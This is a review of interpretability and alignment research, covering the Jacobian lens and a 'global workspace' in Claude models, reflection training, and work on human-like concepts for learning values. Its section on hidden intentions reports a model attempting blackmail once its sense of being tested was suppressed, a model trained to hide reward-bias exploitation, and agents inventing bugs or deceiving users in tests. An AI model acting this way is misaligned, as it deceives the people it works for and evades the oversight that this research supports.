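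To forecast the effect of training, researchers compared the answers in the training data with the answers the model would have given to the same questions. If the training answers have an average projection of 5 on the malice vector and the model's own answers average 2, the difference of 3 predicts that training will make the model more malicious. Subtracting the model's own average matters because answers to questions about crime might have a high projection whoever writes them.

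Larger differences went with larger changes in character. The further a model had moved along a persona vector after training, the more strongly it tended to show the trait, with correlations of 0.76 to 0.97. However, many of the training sets deliberately contained bad answers, and ordinary data with smaller differences would be a harder test.

Chen and colleagues also steered models towards an unwanted trait during training, then stopped steering once training ended. This reduced the change in the models' character. Because the steering vector already supplied the trait, the training data did less to push the models' weights towards it.

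## Which representations a model can report and reason with

People can usually say what they are planning to cook, but not how their muscles keep them upright. Dehaene and Naccache, in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), explain this difference with global workspace theory, which the psychologist Bernard Baars proposed in the 1980s. In this theory, specialised parts of the brain handle tasks such as recognising faces automatically, in parallel and largely in isolation. A small selection of information enters a shared workspace, which broadcasts it to all the other parts. The person can then describe this information, hold it in mind and reason with it.

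Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for a similar division in Anthropic's Claude models. Such a division, if it exists, might help explain why models sometimes fail to act on information that a probe can read. They make claims about what the information does and take no position on whether models have subjective experiences.

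### The Jacobian lens

The researchers built a tool called the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, to find representations that a model could put into words. It gives a ranked list of the words that an activation in a middle layer would, on average, make the model more likely to produce, immediately or later.

The first step is to calculate how a very small change to the activation h at layer ℓ and token t would change the final layer, both at that token and at every later one. The table of these effects is a Jacobian matrix. The second step is to average the tables over all such pairs of tokens and over 1,000 prompts:

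J_ℓ = E[∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t], with t′ ≥ t

One reads an activation by multiplying it by J_ℓ, rescaling the result and applying the model's unembedding, which scores every token in the vocabulary.

Suppose activations have two numbers, and J has the rows (0.5, 1) and (0, 3). The activation (2, 1) becomes (0.5 × 2 + 1 × 1, 0 × 2 + 3 × 1) = (2, 3). If the unembedding scores "eight" by the first number and "spider" by the second, "spider" ranks first with 3 and "eight" second with 2. An older method, the logit lens, skips J and applies the unembedding to (2, 1), which would rank "eight" first. In Claude, the two lenses mostly agree in late layers, but the logit lens gives largely meaningless lists in earlier layers.

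Averaging matters because an activation's effect depends on the prompt. In a question about legs, the main effect of a spider representation may be to make the model more likely to say "eight". Averaging over many prompts isolates the representation's general tendency to make the model say "spider".

Every token has its own J-lens vector. In the example, the vector is (0, 3) for "spider" and (0.5, 1) for "eight". A vocabulary has more tokens than an activation has numbers, so sums of enough J-lens vectors could produce any activation. Gurnee and colleagues therefore define the J-space as the weighted sums of a few J-lens vectors, usually no more than 25, with no negative weights. The J-space part of an activation never accounts for more than about 10% of the variation.

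In Claude Sonnet 4.5, the lists become readable about 38% of the way through the network. From about 92% onwards, they mostly show the next token.

### Reporting a concept and holding it in mind

In the simplest experiment, the researchers asked Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. "Soccer" ranked high in the lens just before the model answered "Soccer". When they replaced the "Soccer" component of the activations with an equal amount of "Rugby", the model answered "Rugby". Across 14 categories, such as countries and animals, these swaps put the new item among the model's five most likely answers in 88% of trials. This is not very surprising, since the lens selects directions that make the model say particular words.

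A harder test is whether a model can report a concept that someone has added to its activations. In 2025, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic injected concept vectors into Claude models and asked whether they noticed an injected thought. At the best layer and injection strength, Claude Opus 4.1 detected and correctly named the concept in about 20% of trials.

Gurnee and colleagues injected J-lens vectors while Sonnet 4.5 read the question, and the model named the right concept in 54% of trials. This rate isn't comparable with the earlier experiment's, because the researchers had already written the start of the model's reply, in which it claimed to have detected a thought. The model only had to fill in the word, so this version can't show that it noticed anything. It does show that the model could report an injected concept, such as "lightning", without the injection making it write that word elsewhere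 in its answer.

Models can also change what is in the J-space when a prompt tells them to. When Sonnet 4.5 was told to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about a painting, "orange" ranked first in several layers. When it was told to work out 3² − 2 instead, "nine" appeared, followed by "seven" in later layers. The model wrote only the copied sentence.

Without instruction, the target concepts almost never appeared. A concept appeared more often when the model was told to ignore it than when the prompt didn't mention it, and most often when the model was told to think about it. But just mentioning a concept could make it appear in the lens almost as strongly as an instruction to focus on it, so much of the effect may come from the word being in the prompt. That explanation is less likely for the arithmetic, where neither "nine" nor "seven" was in the prompt.

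Whether a concept appears in the lens also depends on what the model is asked to do. When Sonnet 4.5 had to predict the next word of a passage set in the past, it used the right tense, but "past" did not appear in the lens. When it was instead asked when the events took place, "past" appeared in the lens as it read the same passage.

### Reasoning in silence

To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", a model has to identify the animal and then recall how many legs it has. "Spider" appeared in the lens in middle layers, though it is in neither the prompt nor the answer. Swapping it for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. On 50 two-step questions like this one, swaps produced the intended new answer in 70% of trials for Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and in 54% for the smaller Haiku 4.5.

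The researchers then asked whether the J-space has a special role or whether any representation of the concept would do. They found a vector for each concept without using the lens, by averaging activations, and split it into the part inside the J-space and the rest. The J-space part made up only 6–7% of the vector's variance in the naming experiment and 10–15% in a set of 90 two-step questions. These are the success rates when they swapped each part:

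| What they swapped | Naming a chosen item (new item in top five) | Two-step questions (new answer first) |
|---|---|---|
| J-lens vectors | 88% | 60% |
| J-space part of the concept vector | 59% | 61% |
| The rest of the concept vector | 5% | 28% |
| The rest, with the concept's J-space part held fixed | 0% | 6% |

The right-hand column is better evidence, because the swapped word there is not the word the model has to say. The last row suggests that the modest effect of the rest came mostly from later layers writing the concept back into the J-space.

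Anthropic published three invited commentaries in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. In one, Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, considers a simpler explanation for answers that seem to take two steps. "France" and "Paris" may share a direction for Frenchness, so swapping the country would also partly swap its capital. If so, the model could name the capital of the country that makes champagne without first working out which country it is. In Claude, however, swapping the intermediate concept took effect about 17% earlier in the network than swapping the answer, which Nanda accepts as evidence that the two steps are separate.

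His own replication on an open model, Qwen 3.6 27B, gave less clear results. Swapping the answer worked better than swapping the intermediate concept, perhaps because his questions were too easy. Nanda and his students reproduced the naming experiment, but with a weaker effect. They also reproduced some of the translation results, but not those on arithmetic or rhyme. He thinks mistakes in the replication or the model's lower ability could explain the differences.

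When Claude was writing a rhyme, the lens showed "fight" after the line "The soldier marched into the night," before the model had begun the second line. That line ended in "the coming fight". Replacing "fight" with "light" changed the ending to "morning light", so the planned rhyme also affected the word before it.

A workspace should make the same information available for many purposes. Swapping "France" for "China" changed the model's answers about the capital, the language and the continent to the right ones for China. But across 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and number words, only 76 of 192 swaps succeeded, rising to 101 when the swaps were made at double strength. Swaps worked best for countries and poorly for number words. They usually failed when the original concept was already weak in the lens, so either the model handles those concepts outside the J-space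 or the lens has the wrong vectors for them.

### What the model can do without the J-space

If the J-space resembles a workspace, routine tasks should not need it. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 eight passages and swapped the name of the passage's language in the J-space, for example from Spanish to French. This is what happened with the Spanish passage:

| Task | Before the swap | After the swap |
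|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author who wrote in it | García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
| Say whether the passage changes language partway | Yes | Yes |

"Spanish" appeared in the lens during all four tasks, but changing it affected only the first two. So a concept's presence in the J-space doesn't prove that the model is using it for the current task.

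In another test, the model continued texts with lines of a fixed width, which requires keeping track of how many characters are in a line. No numbers appeared in the lens, and swapping the representations of numbers in the forties for those in the sixties didn't move the line breaks. When the researchers asked how long one line was, numbers did appear, and the same swap changed the answer from 46 to 65. The model had information about line length in both cases, but it was in the J-space only when the researchers asked for it.

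The researchers also suppressed the J-space more broadly by removing the ten strongest J-lens vectors at each token over a range of layers, except those for words the model was likely to say next. Accuracy on two-step questions fell to nearly zero with the heaviest suppression. The model's summaries, translations, sonnets and analogies became much worse than those of an unaltered Haiku 4.5. It could still classify sentiment, find answers in a passage and answer multiple-choice questions about as well as before. Performance on mathematics problems fell much less when the model wrote out its working, as one would expect if the written steps can replace those in the J-space.

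The division between flexible and automatic tasks is not entirely clear. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, lists recalling simple facts among the abilities that don't need the J-space. Yet suppressing the J-space made answers to open trivia questions much worse, though it didn't affect answers to multiple-choice knowledge questions. Perhaps recognising the right answer is automatic but producing it is not. Gurnee and colleagues admit that they can't predict which tasks will need the J-space, and suggest that one could define automatic tasks as those that don't, which would make it true by definition that automatic tasks bypass the J-space.

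### How much it resembles a workspace

Dehaene and Naccache, who helped develop the neuroscientific version of the theory, call the results a landmark. Their main objection to an early draft was that it did not show ignition, the sudden entry of information into the workspace that is seen in the brain. Near the threshold of awareness, the same faint stimulus sometimes triggers widespread, lasting brain activity and sometimes triggers activity that dies away.

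Gurnee and colleagues gave the model ambiguous words made by mixing the embeddings of two countries in varying proportions. In early layers, the activation roughly matched the proportions of the mixture. From about 38% of the way through the model, it was close to one country or the other and switched sharply between them as the proportions changed. This resembles ignition, but the switch occurred in the whole activation, so it is not specific to the J-space, where it only became sharp somewhat sooner.

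Dehaene and Naccache also thought that 25 active concepts were too many, since people can hold only three or four items in working memory. The researchers then had the model read long lists of words. When the words were unrelated, the lens showed only about six of them at any point, and one or two in any single layer. When the words were all animals, dozens appeared, including animals not yet on the list. The 25 vectors therefore often represent one broad idea, such as "animals", with many words.

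Gurnee and colleagues also tested deliberate avoidance. They gave the model a text that implied France without naming it, and asked it to name either that country or a different one. Removing "France" from the early layers of the J-space hardly affected the model's ability to name France when asked to, but made it fail to avoid the word about five times as often. The model apparently needed an early representation of the country to avoid naming it.

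A transformer still differs from the brain, where signals loop back and can sustain a thought, because it passes information through its layers once per token. Gurnee and colleagues reply that a stack of layers can do the same work as a loop for a limited number of steps, and that the model can go further by writing text and reading it back. They don't claim to have found the separate specialised modules that the theory describes.

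Patrick Butlin, Derek Shiller, Dillon Plunkett and Robert Long, who study the possibility of consciousness in AI, distinguish three claims in their commentary. The first is that some representations are available for report and reasoning. The second is that these representations form a single stream, with shared mechanisms for entering it and acting on the rest of the model. The third is that this stream works like the workspace in the theory. Butlin and colleagues find strong evidence for the first claim but are not convinced of the others. For example, the lens would find representations useful for arithmetic and for poetry even if they reached the output by unrelated routes and had little in common except that both promote words.

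The best evidence of a shared mechanism comes from an experiment on attention heads. Gurnee and colleagues switched off the 1% of heads in the middle layers that best copied J-lens vectors from one token to another. The model's success rate at naming injected concepts fell from 54% to 9%, while switching off random heads did not reduce it. Switching off the copying heads changed the most likely next token at only 5% of positions, so they seem to matter far more for these reports than for ordinary text. Butlin and colleagues respond that the heads were selected by their average scores, so each might copy only a fragment of the J-space.

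### What the lens misses

The J-lens has a vector only for concepts that are a single token in the vocabulary, so "prompt injection" (hiding instructions in text that a model will read) appears as two separate words. The lists also lack structure, so "dog", "bit" and "postman" don't show who bit whom. Because J is an average of linear effects, it can miss a representation that affects the output only in unusual contexts. The researchers can't make sense of some lists, and don't know whether these are noise or concepts they fail to recognise.

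Dimofte, Bau and colleagues (November 2026) compared the lens with probes in *Model Internals Speak Volumes*. They had GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B reason about how to cross a grid. At each token, they added up the probabilities that the lens gave to several hundred direction-related tokens and took the logarithm, which they call the signal's loudness. If only "left", "right" and "up" had noticeable probabilities, of 0.02, 0.02 and 0.01, the loudness would be ln 0.05, or about −3.

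They also trained probes to predict which move the model would choose if it had to stop reasoning at that token. These are the accuracies of linear probes trained on random tokens, where guessing gives 25%:

| Model | Loudest tokens | Random tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 75% | 66% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 43% | 35% |

The relationship held even with direction words and their neighbours excluded, so the probes weren't just detecting what the model had written. Loudness for words about the grid's layout did not predict how well the probes worked. The lens could show where the model was processing a direction, but a probe was needed to find out which one, because the lens identified the move with only 27% and 33% accuracy at the loudest layers.

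Dimofte and colleagues tested one environment and essentially one kind of information, and they did not test whether the models use what the probes read. Their result helps with deciding where to place a probe, but it doesn't show that everything a probe can read is in the J-space, and the line-width experiment is a clear counterexample to that claim.

### Looking for hidden intentions

If a model's silent reasoning passes through the J-space, the lens could reveal plans that the model doesn't write down. Gurnee and colleagues applied the lens to the email-assistant blackmail scenario from the emotion experiments. Before Sonnet 4.5 had written anything, the lens showed "leverage" and "blackmail", but also "fake" and "fictional".

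In 180 runs, the model never attempted blackmail. The researchers then removed the J-lens vectors for "fake", "fictional", "scenario" and similar words. The share of runs in which the model wrote that it was being tested fell from 71% to 3%, and it attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs (7%). Its suspicion that the scenario was a test seems to have contributed to its good behaviour, though in most runs it still refused on ethical grounds.

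Nanda cautions that removing the vectors may simply have kept the model from writing words such as "test", and what a model has written affects what it does next. He still expects some real effect, because the unaltered model didn't resort to blackmail even in runs where it never mentioned a test.

He was more impressed by a case where the lens suggested an explanation he would not have thought of. Opus 4.5 received invented search results claiming that Anthropic had disbanded its interpretability team, and it ignored them in its answer. The lens output included "fake", "injection" and "fraud" as the model read the results, which suggests it had taken them for an attack.

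The researchers also examined a model that others had trained to exploit supposed biases in the systems that score its answers, and to hide this aim. "Reward" and "bias" appeared in its lens output even for questions such as "What is 17 times 23?", but never in a comparison model's. Neither word appeared with the logit lens. A model trained this narrowly may have its aim in the J-space far more often than a model that picked up a bad aim by accident, so the aim may be easier to detect in this test than in real cases.

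Gurnee and colleagues don't consider the lens sufficient for monitoring. A model could carry out a well-practised harmful behaviour without using the J-space, just as it breaks lines at the right width without any number appearing there.

### Training a model to voice its principles

If a model reasons with representations of things it might say, then training it to say something different when interrupted should change how it behaves when nobody interrupts. The researchers also tested this prediction, using a method they call counterfactual reflection training.

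The researchers took 10,000 tasks, let Haiku 4.5 work on each one, and stopped it at a random point. They then added a question such as "What's the most honest thing you can do right now?" To produce a good answer, they gave the model 20 principles from Anthropic's constitution for Claude and had it write a short reflection on the task in its own words. They left the principles out of the training examples and trained the model only to write the reflections, not to complete the tasks.

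One test used 27 long transcripts in which an agent had failed to find a software bug and invented one, and asked the model for a progress report. Another used 100 role-plays with a hidden instruction to deceive the user, such as exaggerating legal risks to win more work. Nobody asked the model to reflect in either test. Another model graded the answers from 0 (honest) to 1 (deceptive):

| Test | Original model | Original, ethics words removed | Trained model | Trained, ethics words removed |
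|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented bug | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.07 | 0.22 |
| Hidden instruction | 0.38 | 0.48 | 0.05 | 0.23 |

Training made the model much more honest in both tests, and words such as "ethical", "honestly" and "truth" became more common in its J-space before it answered. In the first test, removing the J-lens vectors for such words undid most of the improvement and did not affect the original model. In the second test, removing them raised the trained model's deception from 0.05 to 0.23, but it also made the original model more deceptive, so some of that rise may be a general effect of losing those words.

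Nanda likes the method but thinks that other theories of how language models work could also have suggested it. The improvement alone is weak evidence for a workspace, since practice in writing about honesty might make a model more honest through many mechanisms. The first row of the table provides more specific evidence, because most of the improvement there depended on representations of words the model had learned to use in its reflections, even though it wrote no reflections during the test.

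## Training models to have human-like concepts

Counterfactual reflection training changed the concepts in a model's silent reasoning by training it on text. Some researchers have instead trained a model's representations directly to make its concepts more like people's. They hope such a model will be better at learning human values and applying them in unfamiliar situations.

### Fair shares and unlocked buildings

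A system can have the right value and still do the wrong thing if it attaches the value to a different concept. Suppose a young child wants to share juice equally between two glasses, one twice as wide as the other. Young children tend to judge the amount of liquid by its height, so the child fills both glasses to the same level, and the wide glass ends up with four times as much. The child may care about fairness as much as an adult does, but applies it to height instead of volume.

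In *Concept Alignment*, Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024) use this difference between children and adults to argue that AI systems must share people's concepts before they can share their values. Their most serious example is a self-driving Uber car that killed a pedestrian. They blame the death on the system having no concept of crossing a street away from a crosswalk. A rule against hitting pedestrians doesn't protect people the system doesn't recognise as pedestrians. Language models that confuse moral value with price have a milder form of the same problem.

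Having different concepts from people can also mislead a machine that learns values by watching them. In *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment*, Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023) describe an imaginary person, Alice, who likes to get her coffee at a bakery and goes to a fast food restaurant only if she can't reach the bakery. An observer sees her make three trips. On the first, the bakery is easy to reach and she goes there. On the other two, she could reach it only through an unlocked building, but she doesn't know the building is unlocked, so she goes to the fast food restaurant.

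Suppose also that people choose their favourite 90% of the time when they think they can reach both places. The chance of seeing these three trips then depends on what Alice likes and what she knows:

| | Prefers the bakery | Prefers fast food |
|---|---|---|
| Knows the building is unlocked | 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.009 | 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.081 |
| Doesn't know | 0.9 × 1 × 1 = 0.9 | 0.1 × 1 × 1 = 0.1 |

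An observer who assumes that Alice knows about the building uses only the top row and gives the bakery a probability of 0.009/0.09, or 10%. An observer who starts with all four cases equally likely gives it 0.909/1.09, or 83%.

Rane and colleagues ran simulations of this kind on small grids. The usual method, inverse reinforcement learning, infers a person's preferences from their actions, assuming they plan with an accurate map. When the simulated person didn't know about the shortcuts, this method inferred the wrong preferred goal with high confidence, while a method that inferred the person's map and preferences together inferred the correct one. The two methods did about equally well when the person knew the shortcuts. A hundred volunteers who watched the same routes made inferences much like those of the second method.

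### Why a model might not need human concepts

The simulation supports a weaker conclusion than the argument about juice. The successful observer knows that the building is unlocked and works out that Alice doesn't know this, so it represents her view of the city without sharing it. A system may therefore need to represent the concepts people use, but it could still organise its own concepts differently.

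Unfamiliar concepts can also be an advantage. AlphaGo beat one of the world's best Go players with a move that he said no human would have made. Rane and colleagues accept that such behaviour may be desirable for innovation and discovery. They want human-like concepts mainly in systems that work among people, where strange mistakes can be dangerous.

The mathematics of simple networks also supports the objection, because networks that give the same output for every input can have almost any arrangement of hidden activations. But developers can test a real model on only a small share of the inputs it will meet. A model that groups cases as people do might be more likely to extend a rule to new cases as people would, and researchers can test this.

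### Learning which actions are wrong

In *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2024) imagine a household robot that steals candy and is penalised by its owner. The owner wants the robot to conclude that more harmful actions of the same kind are also wrong, without trying them.

The robot's conclusion depends on which actions it represents as similar. In the simplest case, it has scored only one past action, and it predicts a new action's score by multiplying that past score by the similarity between the two actions. Suppose stealing candy scored −10. If the robot represents stealing candy as 0.8 similar to stealing a wallet and 0.2 similar to sharing candy, it predicts −8 for stealing a wallet and −2 for sharing candy. If it instead groups actions by the object involved, these similarities might be reversed. It would then avoid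 sharing candy and be more willing to steal a wallet.

For the real experiment, the researchers wrote 50 descriptions of actions, such as refusing to pay a taxi after a ride. One group of people rated how similar the two actions in each pair were. Other people scored each action from 0 to 100 on ten qualities, including morality, honesty and fairness. The learning agents were simple programs, each with a fixed table of similarities taken from one of 20 language models. Most of the 20 models were embedding models, which turn a sentence into a vector.

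An agent played 1,000 rounds of a multi-armed bandit, a task in which an agent learns the scores of options by trying them. In each round it chose one of ten actions drawn at random from a set of 25, then received that action's score with a little noise added. Afterwards the agent chose among the other 25 actions without feedback.

Agents with more human-like similarity tables generally earned higher scores. For morality, the correlation was 0.36 during learning and 0.63 on the new actions. These agents also chose fewer immoral actions (those scoring below 50) among the new ones, with a correlation of −0.69. During learning they chose slightly more immoral actions, but Wynn and colleagues found that the extra ones scored just under 50 and that the agents chose far fewer actions scoring near 0.

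The main exception was difficulty, where human-like similarities didn't help agents predict how challenging people would find new actions, perhaps because this varies so much from person to person. Some of the smaller correlations are less certain than their p-values suggest, because the tests seem to count repeated runs with the same table as separate observations. With 20 tables, a correlation has to exceed about 0.44 to be statistically significant.

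As a control, the researchers built a similarity table from the number of characters in each description, and also had agents learn to choose long descriptions. These are the average numbers of choices that scored below 50:

| Similarity table | What the agent had to learn | While learning | On new actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| People's ratings | Morality | 38 | 18 |
| Length | Morality | 594 | 438 |
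| People's ratings | Length | 72 | 476 |
| Length | Length | 31 | 531 |

People's similarity judgments helped a lot with morality but little with predicting the length of new descriptions, so they don't simply make every task easier.

The researchers also changed the tables directly, by mixing growing proportions of people's similarities into each language model's. Performance improved for every model. This is better evidence than the correlations, because only the table changed. However, people may rate two actions as similar partly because both are wrong. Their table would then already contain some of the moral scores the agent had to learn. Asking people to ignore morality when they rate similarity would show how much this matters.

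The result may also be weak evidence about today's chat models, which have already learned a lot about what people consider wrong. When nine of them played the game in text, most averaged less than one immoral action per run. The correlation between their scores and their alignment with people's similarity judgements was only 0.10.

### High, low and middling alignment

*Alignment with human representations supports robust few-shot learning* (Sucholutsky and Griffiths, 2023) predicted a U-shaped relationship, in which models that agree with people either a lot or very little would learn new categories from a few examples better than models that agree moderately.

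In their theory, a teacher describes a new object by answering questions such as whether it is more like a dog or a chair. If the teacher and student disagree on a share ε of such questions, each answer gives the student

C = 1 + ε log₂ ε + (1 − ε) log₂(1 − ε)

bits of information. With 10% disagreement, C is 0.53, so the student needs about 1.9 times as many answers as it would with perfect agreement. With 40% disagreement it needs about 34 times as many, and with 50% the answers are useless. With 90% disagreement the figure is 1.9 again, because the student can reverse every answer.

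The researchers then compared 491 image models with more than 425,000 human similarity judgements. As predicted, models with high or low alignment learned better from few examples than models with intermediate alignment, even after correcting for accuracy on their original training task. The most human-like models also performed better on sketches, paintings and photographs chosen to fool image models.

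The theory doesn't fully explain why the least human-like models learn well. The predicted low point in learning is at 50% disagreement with people, which is chance, but the researchers centred the measured curve on the average model. The least human-like models probably don't systematically reverse people's judgements, so they must learn well for another reason. Sucholutsky and Griffiths conclude that human-like representations are often sufficient for these benefits but not necessary.

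### Moving lizards closer to other animals

In *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (2024; published in *Nature* in 2025), Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues retrained several image models to test whether making a model more human-like would improve it, which comparing existing models can't show.

Training needs far more similarity judgements than people have made, so the researchers first built a teacher model to imitate human judgements. They fitted a linear map plus a constant to a large image model's representations so that, given three objects from the THINGS collection, the model would choose the same odd one out as people did. The teacher matched 61.7% of people's choices on new triplets, close to the limit of 66.7% set by disagreement between people. The researchers then ran the teacher on many triplets of other photographs and trained the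 student models to reproduce its probabilities for each choice.

To test the students, they collected new human judgements at three levels. Some triplets compared very different things, others compared things within one category, and others tested the boundary between categories. The table shows how often models chose the same odd one out as most people, where guessing gives 33%:

| Level | Before training | After training | Agreement between people |
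|---|---|---|---|
| Very different things | 36–57% | 66–69% | 62% |
| Within one category | 46–63% | 59–63% | 66% |
| Category boundary | 70–94% | up to 93% | 89% |

A model can score higher than the agreement between people because it only has to match the majority, while individuals often differ from it.

The models improved most at comparing very different things. Before this training, one model represented lizards close to some plants and fruits because the photographs had similar textures, colours or backgrounds. Afterwards, it represented lizards closer to other animals. The models were also more often unsure about the triplets that people took longest to judge.

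The new arrangement helped with tasks that involved no similarity judgements. With one labelled example per category, accuracy rose in 32 of 40 combinations of model and image collection. On photographs that often fool image models, it rose by up to 9.5 percentage points. The researchers measured accuracy with linear probes, so the gains show that new categories became easier to read from the representations, but not that the original classifiers behaved better. Some of the improvement could also come from the teacher's own knowledge of images, since it was already a large model before the researchers fitted it to people's choices. Testing this would require a comparison with students of the same teacher without the human adjustment.

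### Copying another model's arrangement

The source of the arrangement can also be another model. Pogoncheff and Beyeler (2025), in *BIRD*, train a student to reduce

loss = α × (error on its own task) + (1 − α) × (1 − CKA)

where CKA measures how similarly the student and the teacher arrange the same batch of images, and α sets the balance between the two aims.

They trained small teachers to recognise simple images despite 15 kinds of corruption, such as noise and blur. The students learned a harder set of categories and saw only clean images. The table gives their accuracy on clean images and on images with four other kinds of corruption:

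| Student | No teacher | Copying activations | Copying the arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV2 | 51.3% | 51.5% | 54.8% |
| ResNet18 | 52.0% | 52.2% | 57.4% |
| DenseNet169 | 54.5% | 54.9% | 59.0% |

Copying the teacher's arrangement of items closed about a third of the gap to students trained on corrupted images. Copying the activations themselves hardly helped, even with the same teachers and layers. One likely reason is that this method compared the two networks through a trained linear map. Such a map can link two sets of activations even when the distances between items are very different, so the student could match the teacher without adopting its arrangement.

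A student model can copy only what its teacher has. Pogoncheff and Beyeler compared 432 teacher-student pairs and found that the best single predictor of a student's robustness was how well the teacher's features still identified categories in corrupted images. They warn that a teacher might also pass on harmful or biased behaviour.

Their first results with language models were mixed. GPT-2 Small taught two larger versions of GPT-2 to answer questions, and the researchers measured how much of the gap to training directly on correct answers each larger model closed. Copying the arrangement as well as the teacher's answers raised this share from 18% to 24% for GPT-2 Large on science questions, but lowered it from 47% to 43% for GPT-2 Medium on commonsense questions. Neither method helped on a set of yes-or-no questions. The 2026 version of *BIRD* reports that the method also improves the safety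 of language models when combined with Direct Preference Optimization, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers.

### Moral prototypes

*Representational alignment yields generalizable safety in language models* (Li, Teng and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to moral concepts. It starts from prototype theory, which holds that people organise a concept around central cases and judge other cases by how similar they are to these. For example, a robin is a more typical bird than a penguin, and punching a stranger is a more typical harm than publishing their address so that others will threaten them.

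People can usually recognise a harmful request in an unfamiliar form, such as a scene for a play. They may do this by comparing it with prototypes, or typical examples, of harm and help. Suppose a model represents typical harm at (3, 0), typical help at (−3, 0) and a disguised harmful request at (1, 4). The request is closer to harm than to help (4.5 against 5.7). If the model instead had harm at (0.2, 0) and help at (−0.2, 0), the distances would be 4.1 and 4.2, and a small change of wording could move the request closer to help.

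Researchers tested 23 language models and found that they often failed to separate opposed moral categories, or to distinguish typical members of a category from less typical ones. Larger models and models at later stages of alignment training had the same problems.

This seems to conflict with the results of Yu and colleagues, who found directions for moral foundations that matched people's perceptions. Both results can be right because a model may have a direction that separates two categories even if their members are close together overall. Most of the similarity between two activations comes from other things, such as topic.

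The most informative part of the study is a comparison between two ways of training on the same 251,334 human moral annotations. Standard training taught models to give the intended judgements in their responses. The new method, representational similarity optimization, adjusted the models' activations to match the way people's judgements categorise the cases, without training any responses. The results were:

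| | Training on responses | Training on representations |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit moral judgements | Learned as intended | Smaller gains |
| Arrangement of moral categories | Largely unchanged | Reorganised |
| Resistance to adversarial prompts | Worse | Better |

The improvement in the last row held across model sizes, benchmarks and kinds of attack. A model's stated moral judgements can therefore improve while it becomes easier to trick.

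Unsurprisingly, a model can learn new judgements while keeping its old internal arrangement. Swapping the bat network's outputs also changed its answers but not its hidden activations. In *Decoded but Unused*, Konrad, Tanyel and Ayvaz found something similar in a language model. The base model already represented how a prompt framed a moral event, but this representation had no causal effect on its judgement. After instruction training, the same representation influenced the judgement, so the training had changed how the model used it.

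An earlier study, *Mechanistic Origin of Moral Indifference in Language Models* (Li, Teng and Wang, 2026), used sparse autoencoders to find moral features in Qwen3-8B and rearranged the relationships between them to fit human moral data. The altered model won 75% of pairwise comparisons on a separate benchmark of adversarial prompts.

### What else the training may have changed

Training experiments can rule out explanations that correlations can't. When models with more human-like concepts behave better, the cause may be their size or training data. In these experiments, the researchers chose which models received the new arrangement of concepts. Li and colleagues also used the same annotations for both kinds of training, so the difference can't come from one model having seen more information about morality.

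But training changes many weights at once, and some of the changes may have nothing to do with moral categories. Pogoncheff and Beyeler point out that models easily lose aligned behaviour during further training. This could explain why training on responses made models more vulnerable, whatever the responses were about, but not why training on representations made them more robust.

That improvement could be a general effect of training on activations. *Latent Personality Alignment* (2026) trained models' internal activations on abstract personality traits instead of harmful behaviour. This made the models about as robust as an established kind of adversarial training on activations did, and used a thousandth as many examples. If personality traits work too, human-like moral categories may not be essential. A model could also resist more attacks just by refusing more requests of every kind,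 so tests need to include harmless requests that resemble harmful ones.

It is also unclear how much models use moral categories. In *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, Liga and Yu (2026) removed the direction that carries the moral category from the activations of eight models, and the models' moral verdicts became only a few per cent weaker. Training might make a model rely on its categories more, but greater robustness after training wouldn't prove that it had.

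Researchers could check this by repeating the representation training with the human categories shuffled among the cases. The training would be just as extensive but would teach no real moral structure, so any robustness it produced would have to come from something else. They could also remove the new structure from a trained model, much as Anthropic's researchers did with words about ethics after reflection training, and then attack the model again. If it still resisted the attacks, its robustness would not depend on that structure.
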